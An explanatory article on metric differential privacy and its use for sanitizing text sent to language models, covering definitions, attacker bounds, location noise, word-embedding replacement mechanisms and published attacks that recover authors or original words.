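# Metric differential privacy and what a language model's outputs reveal

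## What a distance-based privacy guarantee promises

Metric differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for procedures that take private information and release a partly random output. It limits how well anyone who sees the output can distinguish between two possible private inputs, and the limit loosens as the distance between them grows. The idea grew out of work on statistical databases and on mobile phone location data. Researchers have since applied it to text, and so to language models, which write by predicting one small piece of text after another.

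A deployed language model can leak private information in two ways. First, people paste medical notes, contracts and half-written letters into it, and all of that text reaches the company that runs the model and anyone who later reads its logs. Second, the model memorises some of the text it was trained on, and anyone with access to the model can try to extract those passages by prompting it. *Differential Privacy in Natural Language Processing* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2022) makes a similar distinction between what a representation of a text reveals and what a neural network memorises in training. On the first, it cites a 2002 classifier that guessed an author's gender from vocabulary and syntax with about 80% accuracy, and a 2020 attack that reconstructed nearly 70% of the personal identifiers in medical data from the numerical vectors representing the text. On the second, it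 cites a 2019 finding that a network can completely memorise a secret even if it occurs only rarely in the training text. These results predate today's chatbots, which can leak information in the same two ways.

### Where randomness can enter a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up an embedding for each token: a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. Training tends to place tokens with similar uses near one another, so distances between embeddings carry some information about meaning. Many further layers of computation transform these vectors. At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. Software turns the logits into probabilities by the formula

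p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. It then draws one token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. Temperature sets how random the draw is. If two tokens have logits 2 apart, the better one is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely at temperature 1 and only e ≈ 2.7 times as likely at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token wins every time.

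Noise can be added at several points along this path. A program on the user's device can change words or numbers in a prompt before sending it. A system can add noise to the embeddings or to later internal vectors. The developer can add noise during training, so that no single record shapes the model much. Output sampling is already random, and its probabilities can be adjusted.

Where noise is added determines whom it protects against. Noise added during training does not protect a diagnosis that a user later types into the finished model. Noise added to the answer can hide a confidential document from the person who reads the answer, but not from the provider, which has the full document. To protect a prompt from the provider, the noise must be added before the provider receives anything. In every case, the object of study is a mechanism, a randomised procedure M that turns a private input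 into a visible output.

### From neighbouring databases to distances

Ordinary differential privacy (DP) dates from 2006 and concerns databases with one record per person. Two databases are neighbours if they differ in a single record. A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The guarantee depends only on the mechanism and assumes nothing about what an attacker knows or how clever the attack is, which is much of its appeal. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau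 have deployed differential privacy successfully.

This version needs a trusted party to hold the database. Local DP does without one. Each person randomises their own data before sending it, and the inequality must hold for every pair of possible inputs x and x′:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The classic case is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. The respondent is asked a sensitive yes-or-no question and flips a fair coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin decide whether they say "yes" or "no". Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" three quarters of the time, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the survey satisfies local DP with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A single answer is only weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the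 true proportion can still be estimated from the answers of thousands of people. The coin flips add noise to that estimate. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) observes that the results become useful only over very large collections of data, and gives this as the reason the method has succeeded at companies the size of Apple and Google.

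Averaging over thousands of people doesn't help with a prompt, because the user wants an answer to their own question. Local DP with a small ε would require a question about a rash and a request for a pasta recipe to produce almost the same distribution of messages to the provider, so the provider couldn't answer either of them.

In 2013 Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, proposed that the required similarity should depend on how far apart the two inputs are. Take a set of possible inputs with a metric d, that is, a distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical items, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from x to x″ directly is never longer than going by way of x′. A mechanism satisfies metric DP if, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

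Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Metric differential privacy requires inputs that are close together to produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, but allows inputs that are far apart to produce very different ones. The survey *A Decade of Metric Differential Privacy* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists d-privacy, dχ-privacy, smooth DP and Lipschitz privacy as other names for it.

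Both older definitions are special cases of metric DP. If the inputs are databases and d is the Hamming distance, the number of records in which two databases differ, then neighbours are at distance 1 and the formula becomes ordinary DP. If d instead equals 1 for every pair of different inputs, the formula becomes local DP. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) compared the three definitions in this way in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. They pointed out that moving to metric DP usually makes the reported ε look smaller, though the mechanism may not have changed, and called the move a relaxation of the guarantee more than an improvement.

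Whether metric DP is a relaxation of ordinary DP depends on the metric. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues gave examples of both a stronger and a weaker guarantee. For the stronger one, suppose a database holds salaries between 0 and 1 million, and define the distance between two databases as the total difference in salaries divided by 1 million. Changing one person's salary from one extreme to the other gives a distance of 1, as under the Hamming distance, but changing it from 20,000 to 20,001 gives a distance of one millionth. Every distance is at most the Hamming distance, so this guarantee implies ordinary DP and adds very strong protection for small differences. A salary change of v changes the sum of the salaries by v and moves the database a distance of v/1,000,000, so the sum changes by 1 million per unit of distance, however large v is. Releasing the sum therefore requires no more noise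 than under ordinary DP.

Their example in the other direction is a social network that publishes the earliest registration date among users who meet some condition. Dates span about 5,000 days, and ordinary DP has to hide a change across the whole span. With ε = 0.1 and the standard noise, the average error would be 50,000 days, or about 137 years. If distance is measured in days and protection at level ε covers only changes of up to five days, the average error drops to 50 days. The answer becomes usable because the mechanism no longer hides large differences. For two dates 1,000 days apart, the probability of the same output may now differ by a factor of e^20, nearly half a billion, so the guarantee does not protect against distinguishing them.

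### Privacy as a limit on slope

Taking logarithms gives the definition a simpler shape. The inequality has to hold with x and x′ in either order, so it is equivalent to

|ln Pr[M(x) ∈ S] − ln Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]| ≤ ε·d(x, x′).

A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and that multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Metric DP therefore requires the log-probability of every output to be an ε-Lipschitz function of the private input. Between any two inputs, the log-probability of an output can change by at most ε times the distance between them, so it can still differ greatly when the inputs are far apart.

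Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, used this form to find the best noise for a single number. Among mechanisms that add noise independent of the input, the smallest possible mean squared error is 2/ε². Laplace noise achieves it, with a density proportional to e^(−ε|v|), where v is the amount added. Under ordinary DP, the staircase mechanism has a lower error. But its noise density falls in steps, so two inputs that are very close can lie on either side of a step and give an output quite different probabilities. This jump violates the slope limit for every finite ε.

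When the output has to come from a finite list, such as a vocabulary, the usual tool is the exponential mechanism, which picks output y with probability proportional to e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2). Outputs near the true input are more likely, but distant ones are always possible. The exponent is divided by 2 because changing the input can change both an output's weight and the sum of all the weights, which it is divided by to get a probability. By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x′ changes each of these by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)/2), so the output's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)), which is the limit the guarantee sets.

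### Processing, combining and chaining

Ordinary DP is popular because a few rules let people build large systems out of small private parts. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, list these rules as composition, immunity to post-processing and group privacy. Each has a counterpart in metric DP.

Post-processing means computing on the output without looking at the private input again, and it can't weaken the guarantee. If f is any function of the output, then f(M(x)) is in a set T exactly when M(x) is in the set of outputs that f sends to T, and the inequality already covers that set. If f is random, the argument holds for each outcome of its randomness and so for the average. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) contains the same fact for metric DP as a lemma that covers any remapping of outputs, including the one an attacker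 would choose. So a user can round a noisy value, correct its spelling or pass it through a language model without weakening the guarantee, provided none of these steps uses the original. The guarantee also holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because anything they compute from the output alone is post-processing.

Composition concerns several releases about the same data. Suppose one mechanism has parameter ε₁, another has ε₂, and each draws its own noise. The probability of a pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so the two ratios multiply:

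e^(ε₁·d) · e^(ε₂·d) = e^((ε₁+ε₂)·d).

When noised outputs are combined, their privacy parameters add up, and *Directional Privacy for Deep Learning* (2022) states that this also holds for metric privacy. If a user sends ten independently noised versions of the same note, ε is ten times larger than for one version, and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker. *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, a post on a specialist blog, identifies the combination of several pieces of information as the greatest threat to privacy. Without a rule for such combinations, a privacy definition would be of little use for a service that people use every day.

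Simple addition is sometimes pessimistic. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, worked with a looser definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With no slack in δ, the total of kε for k releases can't be improved, because some mechanisms reach it. A little slack allows a smaller total. An earlier bound quoted by Kairouz and colleagues gives kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)). For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and a slack of one in 100,000, that is about 5.9, compared with 10 from simple addition. Kairouz and colleagues then found the exact optimum. These savings matter most for training, where a developer makes thousands of small noisy steps.

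Chaining is the metric version of group privacy. If the guarantee holds between x and x′ and between x′ and x″, then multiplying the two inequalities bounds the ratio between x and x″ by e^(ε(d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″))). For databases, it is therefore enough to check neighbours. A group of k people has protection at level kε because changing all their records takes k single-record steps. Chaining also explains why the definition uses a metric. If a "distance" broke the triangle inequality by putting x and x″ 10 apart although each was 1 from x′, the formula would permit a ratio of e^(10ε) between them. Chaining shows that the ratio could never exceed e^(2ε), so the stated bound would be slack. *Linear and Range Counting under Metric-based Local Differential Privacy* (2019) gives the general result that any tight bound of this sort is a metric.

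### What an attacker can conclude

A bound on ratios of probabilities doesn't yet say what an attacker learns. Bayes' rule makes the connection. Suppose the attacker is weighing two candidates for the private input, x and x′, and then sees the output z. The odds after seeing it are

Pr(x | z) / Pr(x′ | z) = [Pr(z | x) / Pr(z | x′)] · [Pr(x) / Pr(x′)].

The last bracket is the attacker's starting odds. Metric DP caps the bracket before it at e^(ε·d(x, x′)), so seeing the output can multiply the odds by at most that factor. For example, if the odds of x against x′ start at 1 to 100, with ε = 0.5 and d(x, x′) = 1, they can rise to at most about 1.65 to 100. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues proved a version for attackers who already know that the secret lies in some neighbourhood N. Within N, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(ε·d(N)), where d(N) is the largest distance between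 two points of N, so an attacker who has already narrowed the secret down to a small region gains very little from the output.

The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn from an output, but prior knowledge can turn that permitted gain into full disclosure. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker who knows that a person is at an airport but not which one. Any query useful enough to return local results has to reveal roughly which city the person is in, and therefore which airport. Ordinary DP has the same limit. In a well-known early example, an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A noisy but accurate survey of heights in Lithuania then reveals her height, whether or not she took part in it.

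Many attacks on language models take the form of a yes-or-no test: did this text come from this author, or was this record in the training data? Such a test has a false-positive rate, the share of "no" cases in which it says "yes", and a true-positive rate, the share of "yes" cases it catches. Kairouz and colleagues proved that ordinary DP is equivalent to a pair of limits on these error rates. With δ = 0, and with ε·d in place of ε for the metric version, the limits are

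true positives ≤ e^(εd) · false positives, and
1 − false positives ≤ e^(εd) · (1 − true positives).

The first follows from applying the definition to the set S of outputs on which the test returns "yes", and the second from applying it to the outputs on which the test returns "no". This reading of DP as hypothesis testing is still in use. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) starts from it.

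The easiest figure to grasp is the success rate of a balanced guess, where the attacker faces two equally likely candidates and picks the likelier after seeing the output. The chance of being wrong is Pr(z | x′) / (Pr(z | x) + Pr(z | x′)), where x is the attacker's choice. Since the ratio of the two probabilities is at most e^(εd), the error is at least 1/(1 + e^(εd)) and the success rate is at most

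e^(εd) / (1 + e^(εd)).

With ε fixed at 0.5 per unit of distance, the limits run as follows.

| Distance between the two inputs | Largest probability ratio | Best balanced guess | Most true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 51% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 148 | 99% | 99% |

An ε of 0.5 would count as quite strict for ordinary DP, and it is strict at distance 1, where an attacker trying to guess between two inputs does at most 12 percentage points better than a coin flip. At distance 10, the same mechanism with the same ε may permit near-certainty. A reported ε therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the distance between the inputs that someone would want to make hard to tell apart.

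These are upper bounds, and a real attack may fall well short of them. Even at distance 10, the guarantee still limits what an attacker can do on harder tasks. If the attacker can tolerate only one false positive in a thousand, the true positive rate is at most 15%. And if 1,000 candidates are equally likely and no two are more than 10 apart, the most probable one can reach a posterior probability of at most 1/(1 + 999·e^(−5)), or about 13%. This matters for text, which may have many plausible originals, but the guarantee offers little protection at this distance if the attacker has already narrowed the candidates to two.

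### A distance people understand: location

Metric DP suits physical location well because people already think about location privacy in terms of distance. Someone asking for nearby restaurants doesn't mind the service knowing that they are in Paris but may well mind it knowing the street. Andrés and colleagues studied this case and gave the name geo-indistinguishability to metric DP with straight-line distance on the map.

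Their mechanism reports a random point near the true one. If the user is at x, the probability density of reporting z is

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x, z)).

This is the planar Laplace distribution, whose density peaks at the true location and falls off exponentially in every direction. Its normalizing constant doesn't depend on the true location, so it cancels when we divide the density of reporting z from x by the density of reporting z from x′, leaving e^(ε(d(x′, z) − d(x, z))). By the triangle inequality, the two distances to z differ by at most d(x, x′), so the ratio is at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)), as the privacy guarantee requires.

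To draw a point, the phone picks a direction uniformly at random and then, independently, a radius r with density ε²·r·e^(−εr). This is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/ε, so the average displacement is 2/ε. To sample the radius, the phone draws a uniform number p between 0 and 1 and solves 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr) = p for r. Because a computer draws the radius and angle with finite precision, the noise doesn't quite follow the ideal formula, and post-processing can't repair the flaw. Andrés and colleagues corrected for this by adding slightly more noise, and the increase is negligible at standard double precision.

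In the running example, the user wants a ratio of at most 4 between any two places within 200 metres of each other. That fixes ε at ln 4 per 200 metres, or about 6.9 per kilometre. The value of ε depends on the unit of distance, so 0.1 per metre and 100 per kilometre describe the same mechanism. With ε at 6.9 per kilometre, the reported point is on average 289 metres from the true one. It falls within 390 metres 75% of the time and within 690 metres 95% of the time.

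The probability of any report can then differ by up to a factor of 4 between two cafés 200 metres apart, so someone who starts out thinking both equally likely can guess the right one at most 80% of the time. At one kilometre, five times as far, the permitted factor is 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024. The guarantee then allows a nearly certain guess, which the user in the example doesn't mind. Sending five independent reports from the same café also raises the factor at 200 metres to 1,024. For n reports, Andrés and colleagues gave the combined privacy parameter as nε, and they considered independent noise practical only when n is small.

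The service can still be useful when it receives a false location. To find restaurants within 300 metres of its owner, a phone requests all those within 990 metres of the false location and discards the ones too far from the owner. The larger circle contains the smaller one 95% of the time. Andrés and colleagues estimate the extra download at about 318 kilobytes for restaurants in Paris. The phone has to fix the larger circle's size in advance, because adjusting it to each draw of the noise would reveal how far the false location is from the true one.

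In *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017) thought that researchers had been adopting the guarantee without looking at the numbers. They restated it as a minimum error for the balanced guess. In those terms, an attacker can succeed 80% of the time within 200 metres, which seems weaker protection than "indistinguishable" suggests. Holding the attacker to 60% within 200 metres takes an average displacement of about 1 kilometre, and one report in twenty is displaced by more than 2.3 kilometres. That may be accurate enough for a weather forecast, but hardly for finding a bar. Moving each noisy point to a popular place nearby is post-processing, so it does not weaken the guarantee. In their tests on check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, this cut the average displacement by 37 to 47%, which still left it at about three times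 the protected radius.

They also found that Laplace noise isn't the best choice against a typical attack. For the same average displacement, Gaussian noise, or noise spread evenly over a disc, gave the attacker a higher average error at all distances where any of the mechanisms gave meaningful privacy. But Laplace noise guarantees a minimum attacker error for every output, so a user worried about a single unusually revealing output has reason to prefer it. With locations 100 metres apart and an average displacement of 500 metres, that minimum was 40%. Gaussian noise produced errors close to 50% more often, but guaranteed no minimum.

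Oya and colleagues attributed the large amount of noise needed to a difference between locations and databases. One person barely changes a count over a large database, so a little noise hides their contribution, and a strict ε of 0.01 is practical. A location query consists entirely of one person's data, so applying the same ε to places 100 metres apart would mean displacing the reported location by 20 kilometres on average. A prompt to a language model is like a location query, since all of it comes from one user and the answer depends on most of it. There is also no measure of the distance between two texts as settled as the metre.

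## Replacing each word with a noisy neighbour

Word embeddings offer one way to measure distance in text. If words with similar uses have nearby vectors, the straight-line distance between vectors can replace distance in metres, and the noise that hides a location can also hide a word. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard mechanism of this kind. It is meant for a company that collects words from its users, such as survey answers, and passes them to an analyst who needs the general meaning but not the exact wording. Local DP would have been the natural guarantee, but it gives every word in the dictionary a non-negligible chance of replacing any other. With hundreds of thousands of words in the dictionary, the replacement would almost never be related to the original. Other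 researchers have since proposed the same mechanism for cleaning prompts on the user's device.

### From a word to its replacement

The mechanism handles each word of a text separately, in four steps.

1. Look up the word's embedding φ(w), a vector of n numbers, in a public table such as GloVe or fastText.
2. Draw a noise vector from a distribution whose density at z is proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z.
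3. Add the noise to the embedding.
4. Find the vocabulary word whose embedding lies closest to the result, and output that word.

The last step is necessary because the noisy vector almost never coincides with the vector of a real word.

The mechanism satisfies metric DP with straight-line distance between embeddings. Each vocabulary word has a region containing the points closer to it than to any other word. The mechanism outputs a word exactly when the noisy vector lands in that word's region, so the probability of the output is the noise density added up over the region. As with locations, the triangle inequality ensures that changing the true word from w to w′ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(ε‖φ(w) − φ(w′)‖). Because this bound holds at every point in the region, it also holds for the probability of the output. The proof assumes that no two words share a vector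 and that nobody used the private text to build the table.

In practice, a program draws the direction and the length of the noise separately. For the direction it draws n values from a normal distribution and scales the resulting vector to length 1, which makes all directions equally likely. The length needs more care. In n dimensions, the surface of a sphere of radius r grows in proportion to r^(n−1), while the noise density at each point of that surface falls as e^(−εr). The density of the length is therefore proportional to

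r^(n−1) · e^(−εr),

which is a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε. Its mean is n/ε and its standard deviation √n/ε. With n = 2 this is the map mechanism again, with its average displacement of 2/ε. With n = 300 and ε = 10, the average length is 30, and nearly every draw falls between 25 and 35. Zero noise is the single point of highest density, but there is so little room near it that the noise almost never lands there.

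The same ε therefore means different things in different tables. At ε = 10, the noise is on average 5 units long with 50-dimensional vectors and 30 with 300-dimensional ones, and the words are spaced differently too. Feyisetan and colleagues say they do not claim a guarantee in the classical sense. They recommend choosing ε by simulation, running each word through the mechanism 1,000 times and counting how often it comes back unchanged and how many different words come out. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors and ε = 5, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs.

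For a whole text, the mechanism draws fresh noise for each word, so the probabilities multiply and the exponents add:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·Σ‖φ(wᵢ) − φ(wᵢ′)‖) · Pr[M(x′) = y].

The distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words, position by position. If two notes differ only in that one has "asthma" where the other has "diabetes", the distance between the notes is the distance between those two words. If they differ in twenty words that are 5 apart on average, the distance is 100, and even ε = 1 permits a probability ratio of e^100. An alternative is to measure distance per word and multiply ε by the number of words. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues did this in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) for Yelp reviews averaging 209 words, where an ε of 10 per word gave a budget of 2,086 for each review.

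### The original word or an unrelated one

The metric was meant to make replacements close in meaning to the original words, but Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* that they seldom are. The mechanism tends to return either the original word or an unrelated one.

When Laplace noise is added to a single number, the results get closer to the true value as ε rises, as expected. Asghar and colleagues added noise to 400,000 and rounded to the nearest whole number, repeating this 10,000 times for each ε. They counted a result as close if it was within 100 of the true value. At ε = 0.001, most results were distant. Close results soon outnumbered distant ones as ε rose, and above ε = 1 distant results were very rare.

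They then ran the word mechanism on 5,000 randomly chosen words, counting a word's 100 nearest neighbours as close and the rest of the vocabulary as distant. At low ε, almost every output was a distant word. As ε increased, the outputs shifted directly from distant words to the original word, and close neighbours hardly appeared at any setting. The shift happened between about ε = 10 and ε = 20 with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, and between about 50 and 60 with Word2Vec, another public table.

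Their worked example applies the mechanism to a short medical note about a woman called Maria Gonzalez, using 100-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 10. These are some of the changes:

| In the note | In the output |
|---|---|
| Maria Gonzalez | maria carvalho |
| Riverside Clinic | bottomland clinic |
| diagnosed with depression | diagnosed with evanston |
| March 5, 2023 | 8 4, 2028 |
| 789 Oak Drive, San Francisco | '789 poplar drive, st. antonio |
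| weekly therapy sessions | quiz therapy approaches |

Two of the replacements, "carvalho" and "poplar", are the kind of neighbour the method is meant to produce. Many of the others are not. The diagnosis, for example, was replaced with "Evanston", a city in Illinois. The words "maria", "patient", "clinic", "diagnosed", "prescribed", "medication" and "therapy" were unchanged, as was the house number. When Asghar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it produced a fluent note about a Maria Carvalho who had been diagnosed *in* Evanston. The original surname and diagnosis are gone, but readers can still tell that the patient is called Maria and is in therapy.

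Suppose a neighbour x lies at distance D from the original word w. The noisy vector ends up closer to x than to w only if the noise moves it more than D/2 in the direction of x. In a space with a large number of dimensions n, only a small part of a random vector, typically about 1/√n of its length, lies along any given direction. Noise of length n/ε therefore moves the vector only about √n/ε towards or away from any given neighbour. With 100 dimensions and ε = 10, the noise is 10 units long but typically moves the vector just 1 unit towards or away from a particular word.

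Asghar and colleagues measured the spacing of words in several tables. In the 100-dimensional GloVe table trained on Wikipedia, the halfway point between a word and its nearest neighbour is on average 1.40 units from the word. For a word with that spacing, the noisy point is closer to the original than to its nearest neighbour in about 92% of draws at ε = 10. But a shift of only 0.15 units can bring the noisy point closer to the second neighbour than to the first, so the first is closer in only about 56% of draws. Even for the 101st neighbour, the required shift is only 0.62 units, and the first is closer in about 73% of draws. So when the noise is strong enough to replace the original word, it favours the nearest neighbours only slightly over the rest of the table's 400,000 words.

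Suppose we published each American's home state, leaving out Alaska, by adding noise to their coordinates and reporting the nearest state. A resident of Kansas might be reported as living in Nebraska or Missouri. A resident of Hawaii would nearly always land in the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Only very large noise would change the reported state, and it could change it to any other. Earlier researchers had noticed that isolated words get similarly weak protection. Asghar and colleagues argue that nearly every word is isolated in this way when the embeddings are high-dimensional. None of this violates the guarantee, which gives a Hawaiian very little protection because every other state is so far away.

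The lists of replacements that Feyisetan and colleagues published look better than this. For "hockey", they include "broomball" and "lacrosse". But the lists show which words came out, not how often, and a count of different outputs doesn't distinguish related words from unrelated ones. The software may also matter. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (2024) reports that the public code uses an approximate search for the nearest word, while the original algorithm calls for an exact one. The approximation doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the search uses only the noisy vector, but it can change which words come out.

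Asghar and colleagues propose a fix that uses ranks instead of distances. Once the mechanism has picked a word x*, a second step sorts the vocabulary by closeness to x* and outputs the word of rank k with probability proportional to e^(−cεk), where x* itself has rank 0. With ε = 10 and c = 0.04, the value they chose for 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, this keeps x* about a third of the time and otherwise usually picks one of its first few neighbours. In their tests, the mix of original, close and distant words then resembled the one-dimensional case. The second step depends on x* and not on the original word, so it counts as post-processing and leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. Ranking from the original word would be simpler, but rank isn't a metric, because word A can be word B's second-nearest neighbour while B is A's fourth-nearest, and ranks can also violate the triangle inequality.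 No theory determines c, so it has to be found by trial for each embedding table. The stated ε also doesn't reflect the uncertainty that the second step adds.

### What a word-by-word guarantee leaves out

Better neighbours would not fix the other problems, several of which Mattern and colleagues described in 2022. The output always has as many words as the input, so a ten-word output is possible from a ten-word text but impossible from an eleven-word one. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, and no finite ε can bound it. The guarantee therefore applies only between texts with the same number of words, and anyone who sees the output learns that number. Words missing from the embedding table are also a problem, because they have no vector to add noise to. Leaving such a word in place breaks the guarantee, and deleting it changes the length. Unusual surnames and account numbers are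 likely to be among the missing words.

Mattern and colleagues also object to the summed distance. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", and then add "and will get a coffee" after "great" in both. In each pair, the only difference in style is where the author puts "today". But moving that word shifts all the others, so four positions differ in the short pair and nine in the long one. The distance grows with the length of the text, although the long pair reveals no more about its authors, and ε doesn't reflect this growth.

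The output also reads badly because the mechanism picks each replacement independently of the surrounding words. Mattern and colleagues ran 1,000 words through it and found that, at ε = 8, 17.3% of the replacements were a different part of speech from the original, or about one probable grammatical error every six words. At ε = 10, the figure was 7.8%, or about one every thirteen words. The mechanism never changes word order or sentence length, and both can help identify an author.

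To see how much this matters, they attacked the mechanism. They took 10,000 IMDb film reviews by ten authors and trained a language model, BERT, to identify each review's author. A static attacker trained BERT on ordinary reviews. An adaptive attacker, who knew the mechanism, first ran the training reviews through it. The scores below are correlations, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row is for a classifier, also trained on noisy text, that judged whether each review was favourable.

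| | Original text | ε = 12 | ε = 10 | ε = 8 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author, static attacker | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Author, adaptive attacker | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Favourable or not | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The mechanism looks strong against an attacker who hasn't adapted to it, but at ε = 10 it barely hides the author from one who has. By ε = 6, the text has lost most of its value for judging opinions, and the adaptive attacker can still identify the author fairly easily. The adaptive attacker is the realistic one, because users must be able to inspect a privacy tool, and attackers can then inspect it too.

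Feyisetan and colleagues had reported more encouraging results. They used an auditing program to predict whether a person's search queries had been used to train a model. With 300-dimensional vectors, the auditor did no better than chance up to ε = 23, and reached 75% accuracy only at ε = 52. This is hard to explain, because on the distances that Asghar and colleagues measured, a typical word should nearly always stay unchanged at ε = 23. And at ε = 6 the auditor ranked the queries almost perfectly backwards, so reversing its ranking would have made it a good attack. Much of the apparent protection was probably due to a weak auditor.

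Mattern and colleagues concluded that a mechanism should be free to change a sentence's structure, and proposed paraphrasing with a language model instead.

### Candidate lists and uneven budgets

Other researchers kept the word-by-word approach but changed how the mechanism picks the replacement. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) stretches the noise into an ellipse, so that words in sparse regions are more likely to change. SanText, the mechanism in *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (2021), skips the noisy vector and samples the replacement directly from the vocabulary, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. The truncated exponential mechanism (TEM) also samples words by distance, and adds more noise where words are sparse. Asghar and colleagues tested SanText and found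 that it also almost never picks close neighbours. They expect the same of TEM and the elliptical noise, because the gap between a word and its nearest neighbour remains.

*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, which gives each word a short list of permitted replacements. CusText uses the ordinary ε bound instead of the metric one, so it can work with any measure of similarity. A short list keeps the output sensible, but the ε bound can hold only between words that share a list. If a replacement is on the list for "asthma" but not the list for "invoice", anyone who sees it can rule out "invoice" completely.

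1-Diffractor arranges the vocabulary along a line and adds noise in that single dimension, so it often picks near neighbours. The output stays close to the original in meaning, but this also leaves the writer easy to identify. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested it on Yelp reviews by ten authors. Without any noise, an attacker identified the author of 95% of the reviews. With 1-Diffractor, an adaptive attacker still identified 92% at ε = 1 and 88% at ε = 0.1. The mechanism of Feyisetan and colleagues reduced this to 74% at ε = 1, but little of the original meaning was left. Elliptical noise gave almost the same result, 73%.

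Another option is to treat common phrases, or collocations, as single units. "San Francisco" would then become another place name in one step. In the Maria Gonzalez example, "San" and "Francisco" were replaced separately, which produced "st. antonio". A single word could also replace a two-word phrase, so the output would no longer reveal the exact word count, though it would still reveal the number of units.

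The privacy budget can also vary by word. If word i has its own parameter εᵢ, the total loss between two texts is the sum of εᵢ times the distance at each position, so a name or a diagnosis can get a small ε and "the" a large one. SanText+, a variant from the same paper as SanText, uses word frequencies to decide which words are sensitive and leaves the others unchanged, which amounts to giving them an infinite ε. The resulting text is much more readable, but the method depends on identifying the sensitive words correctly, and the unchanged words give an attacker clean context for guessing the rest.

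### Recovering the original words

A reconstruction attack tries to undo the replacement. Early versions guessed the word closest to the one they saw, or hid each sanitised word and had a language model fill the gap. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out what the best possible attacker would do. Suppose the sanitised text contains the word y, surrounded by other sanitised words c. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is the original word x that maximises

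Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y).

The first factor comes from the mechanism, whose workings are public. The second is how common x is, which Tong and colleagues estimated from 1,000 similar sentences. The third is how well x fits its context. This can't be calculated exactly, so they trained BERT to classify whether a candidate and a context belong together, and applied it to the ten most likely candidates.

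The attack recovered about 50% of the words that CusText had replaced in sentences from film reviews at ε = 4. An attacker who knew the true word frequencies would have recovered about 52%. With a somewhat larger set of reference sentences, using the surrounding words raised the recovery rate only from 50.6% to 50.8%. Most of the leak in that test came from the mechanism's own probabilities and from some words being more common than others. The full attack took less than 25 minutes for 1,000 words.

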